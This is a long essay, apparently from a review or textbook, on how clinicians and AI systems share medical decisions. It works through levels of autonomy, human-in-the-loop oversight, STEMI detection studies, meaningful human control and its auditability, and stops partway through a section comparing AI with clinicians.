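# Sharing clinical decisions between doctors and AI: performance, control and responsibility

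## Decision support, autonomous systems and the clinical decision

Computers have helped clinicians with diagnosis and treatment since the 1980s. In medicine today, artificial intelligence (AI) mostly means software that learns patterns from large collections of examples. It has considerably widened the range of tasks computers help with, which now includes reading scans and heart tracings, estimating a patient's risk, proposing diagnoses and drafting treatment plans.

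Much clinical AI is decision support. A clinical decision support system gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations but leaves the decision to the clinician. *Many roads lead to Rome* (Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a computer-based system that brings together the relevant facts about a patient and presents them to the healthcare worker. An autonomous system's output takes effect for a patient without a clinician reviewing that case first. A decision is joint when a human judgement and a machine output both contribute to the outcome.

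### The steps of one decision

A clinical decision usually involves several steps. For example, a 58-year-old man calls an ambulance because he feels pressure in his chest. Someone first has to gather information: his symptoms and history, an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, and a blood test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. Someone then has to reach a diagnosis. The urgent possibility is a STEMI (ST-elevation myocardial infarction), a heart attack with a characteristic ECG pattern that usually means a blocked artery. Next, someone has to choose an action, such as opening the artery with a balloon catheter, ordering more tests or sending him home. A team has to carry out that choice. The last step is follow-up, with drugs, check-ups and monitoring for a second attack.

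Software can be used at each of these steps. A chatbot can take the history before a doctor arrives. In Taiwan, ambulance crews sent ECGs to an AI model while patients were still in transit. *Artificial intelligence-assisted remote detection of ST-elevation myocardial infarction* reports that the crews received an answer after 37 seconds on average, compared with 113 seconds from online physicians who served 11 fire stations without the model. This comparison covers only speed, and the physicians' response times varied enormously.

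An emergency department tried an alarm that combined chest-pain symptoms, the ECG and the troponin result. According to *An Artificial Intelligence-Based Alarm Strategy Facilitates Management of Acute Myocardial Infarction*, the median time from the ECG to the call for the catheter team fell from six minutes to four. The study compared 57 patients before the alarm was introduced with 32 afterwards, so other changes in the department may have contributed.

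The choice of treatment is hard to hand over to an AI system. One physician whom Van Cauwenberge and colleagues interviewed objected that a system recommends the best treatment in general, while his patient benefits from the technique he knows best. At follow-up, an app can detect that a patient has stopped taking his tablets and remind him to take them.

For the man with chest pain, we therefore need to ask whether the AI decides at each of the five steps. The early steps also constrain the later ones. A physician who approves the treatment without looking at the tracing is also accepting the software's interpretation of it, and if the software misses the heart attack, nobody may ever ask her about the catheter.

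### Three kinds of system

Ethicists who study decision support distinguish three kinds of system by how much of this chain the software takes over.

A *conventional* system analyses the data it receives and returns a statement for the clinician to consider. The doctor submits the ECG, and the program returns "STEMI likely". An *integrative* system requests and collects patient data on its own, presents its result to the clinician and writes it into the electronic health record. In the example, it would retrieve the man's old tracings, compare them with the new one and file its finding. A *fully automated* system evaluates the patient's condition, makes a decision and updates the record with no clinical expert involved. It would summon the catheter team or discharge the patient by itself.

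Integrative systems tend to get less attention than they deserve. The clinician still makes the decision, but she bases it on a file that the software helped to write. For example, if the software enters "low risk" in the evening, the night doctor may read that entry as part of the patient's history.

Autonomy describes whether anyone reviews a system's output before it takes effect, not how good the system is or how often its output is right. An implanted defibrillator, for example, monitors the heartbeat and delivers a shock when the rhythm meets criteria that a cardiologist programmed. Its basic rule is a simple limit on heart rate, but the device is autonomous because no clinician reviews the shock beforehand.

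Some large language models are at the other end. These programs learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. After "the patient complains of chest", a model might give "pain" a probability of 90% and "tightness" 5%, and it writes whole answers by repeating that step. JMIR, a publisher of digital-health journals, reported on a study in which o1-preview, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since replaced, outperformed physicians on some common clinical reasoning tasks. JMIR cautioned that the results do not show such systems are ready to practise medicine independently. A hospital that lets its doctors consult the model is using it as an advisory system, however well the model scores.

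The reasons for granting autonomy often have little to do with accuracy. Kabata and Thaldar, in *Human in the loop requirement and AI healthcare applications in low-resource settings*, describe arrangements that exclude human intervention because nobody with the expertise is available, or because a person could not react in time, as with a fatal heart rhythm.

### In, on and under the loop

People usually describe the human's position in terms of a "loop". *Let Me Take Over* suggests that the word comes from control theory, where a system repeatedly measures its own state and adjusts itself towards a target, as a thermostat does.

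| Position of the human | What happens | The patient with chest pain |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A person must approve, or can change, each output before it takes effect | The program marks the ECG as a heart attack; a physician confirms before anyone calls the catheter team |
| On the loop | The system acts first; a person monitors it and can step in | The program calls the team at once; a cardiologist checks the tracing meanwhile and can cancel |
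| Under the loop | The system decides; a person supplies data or carries out the result | A nurse records the ECG and takes the patient wherever the program assigns him |
| Out of the loop | The system decides and acts with no human review | The implanted defibrillator delivers its shock |

"Under the loop" is not an established term, but the distinction behind it is real. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024) points out that in many systems called "human in the loop", the AI makes the decision and the expert only supplies knowledge or corrections. In the alternative, "AI in the loop", people control a process that would exist without the AI.

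Authors define even the established terms differently. In the American Medical Informatics Association's chart *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*, a person "on the loop" supervises the system and intervenes if needed. Kabata and Thaldar limit that person's role to the design and monitoring cycles. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* uses the term for tools that start an action without prior review while staff check afterwards, which makes an on-the-loop system autonomous in the sense defined above. Some writers add a person "in command" or "over the loop", who decides whether to deploy the system, or who sets its objectives and reviews results in bulk.

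Each form of human oversight has a weakness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that approving every case turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high, that monitoring depends on vigilance, which fades, and that reviewing cases in bulk catches harm to an individual late.

Rubber-stamping matters most in medicine, where having a clinician in the loop is the standard reassurance. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) explains that this reassurance can be empty because a person can be a necessary step in a process without overseeing it. Oversight requires the ability to stand outside the process and stop or correct its output. A physician who clicks "confirm" on 200 normal ECGs in a shift is a necessary step, since there is no output without the click, but may not be overseeing anything. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues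 that the loop metaphor obscures what people in these systems do and makes the systems look safer than they are. The criticism is fair when the phrase is used alone, but it loses most of its force when a description states who sees what, when, and with what power to change it. Such a description still leaves open whether that power amounts to meaningful human control, which is control sufficient to keep a system responsive to the relevant human reasons and to leave someone fit to answer for it.

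### Joint decisions and shared decision-making

A joint decision combines a clinician's judgement with a machine's output. It differs from shared decision-making, in which the clinician and patient choose together, with or without a machine.

Chest pain is a good example of the practice. Many patients who come to an emergency department with chest pain are at very low risk, but hospitals still admit them for observation and heart tests. Chest Pain Choice, a decision aid built around a pictogram, shows these patients their own risk of an acute heart problem over the next 45 days and their options. *The Fast and the Furious*, a review of ways to rule out heart attacks quickly, reports a single-centre randomised trial in which the share of patients who chose admission for further testing was 19 percentage points lower with the aid than with usual care. The size of the effect is uncertain, with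 a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 31 points. Patients who used the aid also knew more about their condition. *Effectiveness of the Chest Pain Choice decision aid in emergency department patients* sets out the plan for a later trial, which tested the aid in five emergency departments with patients' knowledge as the main outcome.

Conversely, a physician and a program can make a joint decision without the patient's involvement. For example, both may read an unconscious man's ECG before the physician sends him for cardiac catheterization.

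Suppose a program estimates a woman's 45-day risk at 2%, while her doctor, who knows her family history, thinks it is nearer 4%. Neither the program nor the doctor can determine without her what that risk means for someone who lives alone an hour from the hospital. *Impacts of Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes another layer in the relationship between professional and patient.

Clinicians contribute more to some joint decisions than to others. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) describes a workflow in which clinician and AI receive the same data at the same time and the clinician then makes the final decision. A physician who interprets the tracing before seeing the AI's output adds a second opinion, but one who first sees the tracing labelled "normal" may add much less. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) points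 out that assessing a system takes a judgement at least partly independent of it.

### Measuring how well a system does

Researchers judge whether a diagnosis is right by comparing it with a reference standard, such as a biopsy or the opinion of an expert panel. If a panel finds heart attacks in 10 of 100 ECG tracings and a program flags 9 of those 10, its detection rate is 90%. If X-ray images of the arteries later show that the panel was wrong about two of the ten, the 90% is only the share of the panel's positive diagnoses that the program matched, not the share of actual heart attacks it found.

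*Sensitivity* is the share of people with a condition whom a test correctly flags. *Specificity* is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* measured both at a hospital in Busan, South Korea, in 2024, with a blinded expert panel as the reference standard. For STEMI, the AI had a sensitivity of 96.7%, compared with 68.3% for physicians working alone. Its specificity was lower than theirs, at 75.9% compared with 84.5%.

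If 60 out of 1,000 patients had a STEMI, at these rates the AI would find 58 of the heart attacks and the physicians would find 41. Among the other 940 patients, the AI would raise about 227 false alarms and the physicians about 146. The AI would therefore find 17 more heart attacks but raise about 81 more false alarms. Many people would accept that trade-off, but the percentages alone are not enough to decide whether it is worthwhile.

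The design of a study matters as much as its scores. In a vignette study, clinicians or AI systems judge written cases instead of treating patients. For example, fifty doctors might each diagnose ten cases, five with AI advice and five without, and score 76% with the advice and 70% without it. Such studies are cheap and put no patient at risk. But whoever wrote the case has already done the first step of the decision by selecting the facts that matter.

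A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to receive an intervention or not, so that the groups otherwise differ only by luck. The ARISE trial in Taiwan tested AI alerts for STEMI this way. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* lists 43,234 patients and a median "door-to-balloon time", the interval between arrival and the opening of the artery, of 82 minutes with the alerts and 96 without. The large total makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is, because the analysis included only 77 patients in one group and 68 in the other, according to *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease*. The same paper notes that the researchers did not analyse all patients in their originally assigned groups, which may have favoured the AI.

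ARISE still shows whether care changes when staff receive the AI's output, which the accuracy figures from Busan do not. The Busan hospital also studied outcomes, but it showed staff the AI's reading on alternate days, a predictable schedule rather than a random one. High diagnostic accuracy does not by itself improve patient outcomes, as *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* notes for ECGs.

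### Performance, control and responsibility

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued in the medical journal JAMA that AI alone is likely to outperform physicians in cognitive medical functions, whether or not the physicians use AI. According to Medical Economics, they predict that autonomous AI could be ready for some, maybe many, clinical workflows by 2030. They name five tasks in which they say AI already rivals or outperforms physicians: eliciting information, listing possible diagnoses, specifying tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines and managing chronic disease. These tasks cover most of the chest-pain patient's care, but not the catheter procedure. The investment firm Khosla Ventures also carries the article on its website, and the firm's stake in the matter is a reason to examine the evidence closely. In *Insights from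 Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji replies that medicine's decades of experience with quality improvement call for caution.

A better performance record does not automatically give a doctor or an AI the right to decide, so who should control what is a separate question. Van Cauwenberge and colleagues interviewed 24 physicians at Ghent University Hospital. The physicians were willing to hand over many tasks, but many of them wanted a physician to make the final decision. Some wanted to remain in charge, others needed to understand what was going on, and others appealed to their professional autonomy. None of these reasons shows that patients fare better when the physician makes the final decision.

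Sharing decisions with AI also raises the question of who is responsible for harm. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them (BMJ Future Health, 2026). If a physician reviews and approves the program's "no STEMI" result at three in the morning and the 58-year-old man dies at home, her approval is on file. But the manufacturer chose the program's alarm threshold, and the hospital decided how many tracings she had to approve that night.

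## Meaningful human control as a joint decision

The physician who approved the "no STEMI" result at three in the morning was in the loop, but whether she controlled the decision depends on how long she looked at the tracing, what she knew about the program and whether she could have called a cardiologist. Meaningful human control concerns such questions. The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where people worried that nobody would be accountable if a machine committed a war crime.

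### Why a human's approval is not enough

A hospital's log of approvals may not show how much control physicians had over the decisions. Suppose the log shows that two physicians each approved 40 of a program's discharge recommendations in a shift. The first opens every tracing, compares it with the patient's older ones, and overruled the program twice last week. The second sees only a green label, and her department requires a written justification whenever she overrules the program.

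*Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* (Hille, Hummel and Braun, 2023) summarises three reasons why keeping a human in the loop is not enough, which the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave in 2018. First, knowing that a person is in the loop gives us little idea of how much control she exercises, or what information and options she has. Second, she may contribute to the result without being able to understand what the system is doing and respond to it. Third, moral or legal responsibility may require more than the ability to change the outcome. The physician with the green label has that ability, but almost no information on which to base a change.

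Meaningful control also requires enough time. In a study of surgical robots quoted by Hille and colleagues, Ficuciello and colleagues argue that control is not "meaningful" if a person gives only a "perfunctory validation" of what the robot does, with too little time or reason for an informed judgement.

### Keeping the authority to decide

An early account of meaningful human control in hospitals (Braun and colleagues, 2021) starts from the idea that humans keep the authority to decide. *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) describes the account's three aspects: the law should ensure that a human who can be held accountable is in the loop, patients should have a say in who uses their data and for what purpose, and clinicians should decide when to follow a recommendation and when to depart from it.

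For example, a program recommends a blood thinner for an 82-year-old woman because her risk of stroke is high. Her doctor knows that she has fallen four times this year and could bleed badly. On this account, the doctor may withhold the drug without asking anyone's permission, the woman has a say in whether her records are used to train the program, and the law makes clear who is responsible for the choice.

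Pozzi and Santoni de Sio object that the account is too general, because it gives no way to find out whether clinicians who use a particular system actually control it. The objection is fair, since a hospital could formally satisfy the account by writing "physicians may always override" into its rules, even if no physician there had overridden anything for a year.

A newer account also centres on the clinician's authority but derives it from the purpose of medicine. In *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) follow the medical ethicist Edmund Pellegrino, for whom clinical judgement has to settle what can be wrong, what can be done and what should be done for this patient. AI can help with the diagnosis and the list of options, they argue, but what should be done depends on the patient's values and circumstances and calls for practical wisdom. They therefore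 propose five requirements:

- clinical judgement comes first
- nobody forces automation on clinicians
- outputs are traceable and explainable
- the use of AI is transparent to patients
- clinicians retain their authority

Omeljančiuk and colleagues say that when a tool demonstrably reduces errors, a clinician who declines to use it without justification is failing professionally. Their argument for the physician's authority is weaker than it looks, because if the right treatment depends on the patient's values, that supports giving the last word to the patient at least as much as to the physician.

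### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own, more specific account builds on a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about how people control their everyday actions. Roughly, a person controls an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this idea from one person's mind to an arrangement of people, software and rules. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio restate the two conditions that result.

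*Tracking* means that the arrangement responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Its behaviour reflects their intentions, values and norms, and changes when these change. *Tracing* means that at least one person, and ideally more, understands what the system can really do and knows that they are morally responsible for its behaviour. That person may be a designer or a user of the system.

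Suppose the hospital treating the 58-year-old man with chest pain uses a program that calls the catheter team whenever it estimates the probability of a heart attack at 20% or more. The cardiologists chose 20% because they consider a missed heart attack much worse than a false alarm. We can test tracking by changing the reasons and checking whether the process responds. If false alarms start to exhaust the only team on duty, the cardiologists should be able to raise the threshold to 30%. If the man has refused invasive treatment in writing, something in the process should stop the team from preparing him for a catheter. If only the manufacturer can change the threshold and nobody acts on the refusal, tracking fails, however accurate the program is.

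Tracing requires a person who understands the program's limits and accepts responsibility for its use. The head of cardiology could be that person if she knows that the program misses about 3 in 100 STEMIs, as the one in Busan did, and accepts that she answers for using it at that setting. A night physician who believes that it never misses one does not satisfy the condition. If everyone in the hospital believes that, only someone at the manufacturer could satisfy it.

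Neither condition requires a person to approve each case, so an implanted defibrillator can be under meaningful human control. A cardiologist who understood the device programmed it for reasons the patient shares, and she can switch off the shocks if he is dying and no longer wants them. The physician with the green label, who reviews every case, may have less control than that cardiologist. Tracking and tracing may also both hold while a surgical robot acts alone in an emergency, if the surgeons understand the robot and chose for good reasons to let it do so. This is relevant to a criticism Hille and colleagues found in the literature, that in some emergencies a surgical robot should act without meaningful human control for the patient's good.

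The account's weak point is the phrase "at least one", because a single engineer 5,000 miles away could satisfy tracing for a ward she has never seen. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio close this loophole for medicine. They say physicians themselves need to have control, because particular responsibilities arise between clinician, patient and machine, so it is not enough to trace responsibility back to just anyone in the chain, such as a lawmaker.

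### When what people know cannot reach the system

A system cannot respond to reasons that never reach it. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio illustrate this with NarxCare, software that US clinicians use when they treat pain. It scores each patient's risk of misusing opioids, strong painkillers such as morphine. The physician sees the score in the patient's record and formally decides whether to prescribe.

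The company has not disclosed all the inputs to the score. According to Oliva, a critic of the system whom Pozzi and Santoni de Sio cite, the inputs include how far a patient travels to a doctor or pharmacy, because long trips can indicate that the patient collects prescriptions from many doctors, though they can also indicate that the patient lives in a rural area. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio also mention a study in which 20% of the patients flagged for apparently shopping around for drugs had a cancer diagnosis.

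In one reported case, a hospital discharged a woman with endometriosis, a painful disease of tissue resembling the lining of the womb, after she received a high score, without giving her a chance to explain. Her record was later found to include medication for her pet. Cleaner data would have prevented that error, but some of what matters in pain treatment, such as how a patient lives and what she can bear, can only come from the patient. A physician who trusts the score over anything she says cannot take that knowledge into account.

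Pozzi and Santoni de Sio call this *epistemic injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people in their capacity as knowers. They describe three ways it can undermine tracking. Clinicians may treat a patient as a source of data and not as someone with something to tell them. If they repeatedly dismiss her, she may lose confidence in her ability to contribute, or she may decide that explaining herself is pointless even though she still can.

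The decision can also fail to reflect the physician's reasons. A physician who prescribes opioids to a patient with a high score risks legal liability and even her licence, while one who follows the score avoids that risk. She formally has the final say, but the penalties all push her to follow the score, even when she is right that a patient needs morphine.

The evidence for these mechanisms is uneven. Clinicians have said in print that fear of criminal liability could compromise their care, and in one study participants reported declining to prescribe to new patients with worrying drug-monitoring profiles, except for acute, verifiable conditions. The claim that patients silence themselves because of the score is a plausible inference rather than a finding. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio chose a case in which the patient's own account matters a great deal, and they accept that it may matter less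 in radiology. Still, the example shows that a hospital can have very little control even with a human in the loop who has an explicit right to override.

### Exchanging reasons before deciding

If control requires that reasons reach the system, a yes-or-no approval at the end does not provide it. Wilson, Natali and colleagues, in *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, divide a combined decision into three processes. *Modelling* is analysing the task itself, such as predicting a risk. *Exchanging* is passing information back and forth so that the parties' views can converge. *Resolving* is concluding the decision, for example by consensus or by a series of smaller decisions.

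In the earlier example, a program put a woman's 45-day risk of a heart problem at 2%, while her doctor thought it was nearer 4%. Both numbers come from modelling. In an exchange, the program might list the facts behind its estimate. The doctor would notice that the family history was missing and enter it, and the estimate might rise to 3%. She would also see that the normal blood test counts for more than she had assumed. She and her patient could then resolve the matter by choosing a second blood test instead of a night in hospital. If the screen only lets the doctor accept or reject the 2%, there is no exchange. Wilson and colleagues think progress is most needed in exchanging and resolving.

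The exchange matters most when physician and program come to different conclusions. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, separate real disagreements from errors, using three patients whom a physician examines for breast cancer with a program as second opinion:

- The physician copies a patient's earlier cancer treatment wrongly from the file and plans a first-time treatment. This is a *mistake*, and the program's result should prevail.
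- The program misreads the images and reports late-stage cancer in a woman with no complaints. This is a *malfunction*, and the physician should prevail.
- The physician sees no cancer, the program finds an early stage of the disease, and neither has made an evident error. This is a *disagreement*.

On their account, a disagreement is meaningful only if the physician can understand how the program reached its result. Suppose the program outputs only "malignant, 71%". The physician can trust or distrust the number, but she has no reasoning to check. If the program also marks a cluster of calcium specks in the upper left of the image, she can look at the specks and form her own view. Chatbots have made explanations easier to get since 2022, but a fluent explanation may not describe what produced the result.

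If the physician and the program still disagree, Kempt and colleagues let the physician make the final decision, because she can take responsibility and the program cannot. They call this her "prerogative to be wrong". She must still give reasons if she rejects a reasonable result, as she would if she rejected a colleague's second opinion. Braun and colleagues had considered it a misnomer to speak of deviating from the system, because most clinical situations have no single correct way forward. Kempt and colleagues reply that physicians experience these situations as disagreements anyway, and that a clinic's rules should take account of this.

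I think Kempt and colleagues are right about that, but their rule requires a physician to justify her decision only when she departs from the program. They themselves worry that physicians will let the program go first and adjust their own diagnosis to avoid a conflict. Requiring reasons only for disagreement makes that more likely, so it would be better to require them for agreement too.

### The reflection machine and the patient with back pain

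One proposal does require reasons in both cases. *Reflection Machines* (2023), by Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues, describes a second program that questions the physician about her decision instead of recommending one. It also presents counterarguments to make her think again, whether she accepts or rejects the first program's advice. This is meant to counteract over-reliance, the tendency to accept machine advice that is wrong.

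Their example involves a Dutch decision tool for chronic low back pain. Patients fill in questionnaires, and formulas derived from earlier patients' results estimate how likely each new patient is to do well with each of three options: spinal surgery, a combined physical and psychological programme, or no specialist treatment.

A 40-year-old man has had back pain for over a year. Physiotherapy has not helped. He takes morphine, cannot work and feels depressed. After he walks 500 metres, the pain gets worse and spreads to both legs, but the leg pain goes away after some rest. He tends to lean forward, and walking downhill is harder than uphill. The tool estimates his chance of benefiting from surgery at 28%, and after discussing the answers with him, the surgeon sends him to the combined programme.

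He becomes more positive there, but the pain persists. Then a physiotherapist wonders whether he has spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal that can press on the nerves. An MRI scan confirms it. Surgeons operate, and three months later he has no symptoms.

The tool had not ruled surgery out: if his probability of a good result was 28%, then 28 out of 100 patients like him would do well after an operation. But the number drew attention away from the symptoms that made him different from the other 72. According to Haselager and colleagues, orthopaedic surgeons rate the tool as very helpful, but most know that it can encourage tunnel vision, and a poor prediction for surgery strengthens an existing bias against operating.

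A reflection machine would build its questions from three kinds of evidence. In this case they might look like this:

| Evidence | A question for the surgeon |
|---|---|
| The weakest evidence for the decision | The estimate comes from patients whose pain mostly has no known cause. Why should it apply to this man? |
| The strongest evidence for the alternative | What explains leg pain that starts after 500 metres and stops with rest? |
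| Missing evidence that could change the decision | Would an MRI scan change your plan? |

The wording is mine, but the leg-pain question is essentially what occurred to the physiotherapist. It is a good question, but we already know the answer. Haselager and colleagues picked a case in which the first program misled the surgeon, and a reflection machine would also question her when the program is right. If she takes three minutes to answer, she will spend five hours on 100 patients. That is worthwhile if it spares several of them months of pain, but hard to justify if it spares none. The machine would also need information that this pattern of leg pain suggests stenosis. If the first program performs badly on unusual patients because there is little data about them, the second program needs another source for that information.

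The paper reports no test results that would settle the matter. At the time, the machine for back pain was hypothetical, although Cornelissen and colleagues had built a technical proof of concept of the general idea. Haselager and colleagues say a test should measure whether physicians rely less on wrong advice, whether their decisions become more accurate, how much longer those decisions take, and how physicians experience the questions. They also want to interview patients. Until such results are in, the reflection machine is promising but unproven as a safeguard. Haselager and colleagues also caution that the machine brings its designers into the chain as new participants, and that it will be one more black box if it becomes too complex.

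### The patient as someone who asks questions

Salloch and Eriksen (2024), in *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, want clinicians and patients to interpret a program's output together, which they call *co-reasoning*. They draw on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant, in which people who reason together are "fellow workers". They say that patients mostly contribute preferences in ordinary shared decision-making, but in co-reasoning also help work out what is true.

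She does not need medical expertise for this. Our patient with back pain could have asked, "Was my leg pain counted in that 28%?" The surgeon would then have had to find out what the questionnaire covered and explain why the leg pain did or did not matter. Salloch and Eriksen cite research on accountability, which found that people reason more carefully when they know they will have to give reasons but do not know which reasons will be asked for. They also describe a clinician who, during the testing of a decision aid, doubted that patients could grasp the concept of uncertainty. Whether they can is a factual question, and the way to answer it is to talk to patients.

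There are reasonable replies to two objections to co-reasoning. The first objection is that it demands too much of busy clinicians and sick people. Salloch and Eriksen answer that parts of it already happen in practice, and that clinicians should interpret its demands so that they fit with other concerns, such as efficiency, instead of weighing one against the other. The second is that patients would end up sharing the blame. Salloch and Eriksen reply that answering questions about your reasons is different from being liable for the result.

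A harder problem is that Salloch and Eriksen suggest a patient's questions will counter automation bias, even though they report that making users more accountable has had little success against it. They may be right, because a patient in the room is harder to ignore than a policy. But they do not cite a trial that shows this effect, and a patient who has just received a frightening result may not be in a state to question anyone closely.

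### What a hospital has to provide

The philosophical accounts leave open what hospital managers should do in practice. A 2026 commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, as summarised in Duke Health's *Comment*, argues that human judgement protects patients only if clinicians have knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations and the practical ability to intervene.

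Authority and ability are easy to confuse. A nurse may be allowed to stop an automatic insulin pump but be unable to because only the day shift has the password. A trainee surgeon may have the reverse problem if he can reject a recommendation with one click but his supervisor will reprimand him for it. According to the commentary, hospitals should build the four conditions into a system from its purchase to its retirement, rather than depend on individual vigilance.

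The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) also spreads oversight beyond the bedside. AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* distinguish four loops in which humans need to be involved. Applied to the tool for back pain, they raise different questions:

| Loop | What it covers | The back-pain tool |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Clinicians and patients help to design and refine the tool | Did anyone ask patients which symptoms the questionnaire misses? |
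| Clinical | Who receives and interprets the output, and whether they accept, modify or override it | Does the surgeon see the 28% before or after she examines the man? |
| Governance | Who approves the tool, for what use and on what evidence | Who decided where a patient with a low estimate goes next? |
| Learning | Who monitors performance and manages updates | Does anyone count the patients who turned out to need surgery after all? |

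Haselager and colleagues expect physician assistants, who know less about when surgery is appropriate, to hold the non-surgical consultations. Once a patient is on the non-surgical path, it is difficult to redirect him, and a surgeon who never sees him cannot help him, however attentive she is.

AMIA argues against relying on the clinical loop alone because clinicians are trained in medicine, not computing, yet hospitals expect them to understand an algorithm well enough to overrule it during a consultation. AMIA also wants humans to review a system's explanations and documentation rather than leave this entirely to a second AI. A reflection machine is compatible with that only if the physician does the reflecting.

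### One minute per recommendation

The accounts lead to different conclusions when time is short. Suppose a physician receives 60 recommendations in an hour, six of them wrong, and needs four minutes to check one properly against the patient's record. She could check 15 and approve the other 45 unread. If she picks the 15 at random, she can expect to come across one or two of the six errors. Or she could spend a minute on each recommendation, which would let her read them all but leave no time to open the records.

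She can reject any of the 60, so she passes if the only requirement is that a human has the authority to decide. This is a good reason to require more. She fails van de Sande and colleagues' conditions because she has no time, and more training or a more prominent override button would not change that. Co-reasoning is impossible because the patient could barely finish describing her symptoms. Kempt and colleagues' requirement that she give reasons for a rejection makes agreement even more attractive, because writing down a reason takes the whole minute and agreeing takes a second.

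A reflection machine would make things worse if it questioned the physician every time, because at 30 seconds per question it would use up half of her hour. It might help if it questioned her only about the 10 cases with the strongest evidence against the recommendation, which would take five minutes. But then the machine, not the physician, would choose which cases deserve thought, and somebody would have to check how well it chooses.

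The process could still satisfy tracking, which requires it to respond to the right reasons, if the hospital had built those reasons in beforehand, for instance by sending every patient who has refused a treatment to a separate queue. It could satisfy tracing if the head of department who set the pace understood the program's error rate and accepted responsibility for it. That could be enough under the 2018 wording, but not under Pozzi and Santoni de Sio's stricter reading for medicine, because the physician who meets the patients has no real control.

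I think the stricter reading is right that the physician does not control these 60 decisions, but the looser one is right about where to look for a remedy. Telling her to be more careful will not help. In AMIA's terms, the fault lies in the governance loop, with whoever approved the pace. That person can give her fewer recommendations or more time. Alternatively, the hospital can admit that the program is making most of these decisions by itself and hold the program to the standards for an autonomous system. If the hospital keeps the pace, it should not cite her approvals as proof of human control.

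### Is the concept too vague to audit?

Critics can reply that this shows how elastic the concept is. If the same physician is in control on one interpretation and not on another, an inspector would struggle to record whether there is control. A review by Hille and colleagues gives this criticism some support. They examined 42 health-related publications that had appeared by September 2021 and concluded that there was no robust concept of meaningful human control for health. Of the 168 passages they analysed, 124 gave no purpose for the control. Only eight of the 42 publications mentioned tracking and tracing.

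The review divides the work into *enabling* control, *exercising* it and *evaluating* it. The publications covered the first two far more than the third, and few specified who should check that control exists. Designers appeared 19 times as enabling control, clinicians 25 times as exercising it, and executive authorities only twice as evaluating it.

Defenders of the concept have several answers. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio regard tracking and tracing as requirements that engineers can design for, even though what counts as a relevant reason varies with the setting. Salloch and Eriksen are deliberately vague about how to organise co-reasoning, because screening healthy adults and treating a sick child call for different procedures. Hille and colleagues propose a repeated cycle of enabling, exercising and evaluating control, in which the evaluators check whether control has served its purpose.

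I think the most convincing answer is that an inspector can check a good deal without a finished theory. She can measure how many minutes physicians have for each case, ask them how often the program is wrong, and compare their answers with the true rate. She can also have someone try to stop the system at night, and find out what happened to the last five people who overruled it. She should not rely on the log alone, because an orderly record can omit the real reason for a decision. Wilson and colleagues, for example, mention a doctor who marks a referral for heart surgery as an emergency because the quota for ordinary referrals has run out.

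Such an inspection is much better at detecting the absence of control than at proving its presence. A hospital fails if it allows only thirty seconds per case or has a stop button that nobody can reach. But a hospital could pass every check and still use a score that leaves out what its patients know, and the checks cannot establish whose reasons ought to count. Hille and colleagues also warn that people may treat the label "under meaningful human control" as a justification for using a system, a danger they call the *labelling gap*. A clinic might have full control over a program that predicts which patients will pay their bills, but it would still be wrong to let that program decide who gets an appointment.

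## What it means for a system to outperform clinicians

How much of a decision a physician should keep depends partly on whether she or the program decides better. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared an expert's judgment of the facts about a person with the result a clerk would get by putting the same facts into a formula. In the twenty or so studies he found, the formula almost always did at least as well as the expert.

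In 2000, William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison between formulas and experts with 136 studies from medicine and psychology. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. They clearly beat the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts clearly won in only 6% to 16%.

One likely reason is consistency. A formula that adds one point for age over 65 and two for an abnormal ECG gives the same patient the same score every time. But in these studies, people had already chosen, collected and coded the facts, so the formula only had to predict a defined outcome. Claims about AI now extend to taking histories, ordering tests and planning treatment, and the older result does not show whether AI outperforms clinicians at those tasks.

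### What a comparison has to fix

A claim that a system outperforms clinicians means little unless we know what the task was, who the clinicians were and what they could consult, what information each side had, and how performance was measured.

Reading the ECG of the 58-year-old man with chest pain is a different task from deciding whether to open an artery. A program might read 1,000 ECGs more accurately than cardiologists even though nobody has tested it on a treatment decision.

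Whether a system outperforms clinicians can depend on which clinicians it is compared with, because a system could do better than most medical students and still be a poor substitute for an expert. In *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026) had an AI system manage four simulated emergencies by itself and compared it with both groups, using more than 14,000 attempts by medical students and an expert emergency physician.

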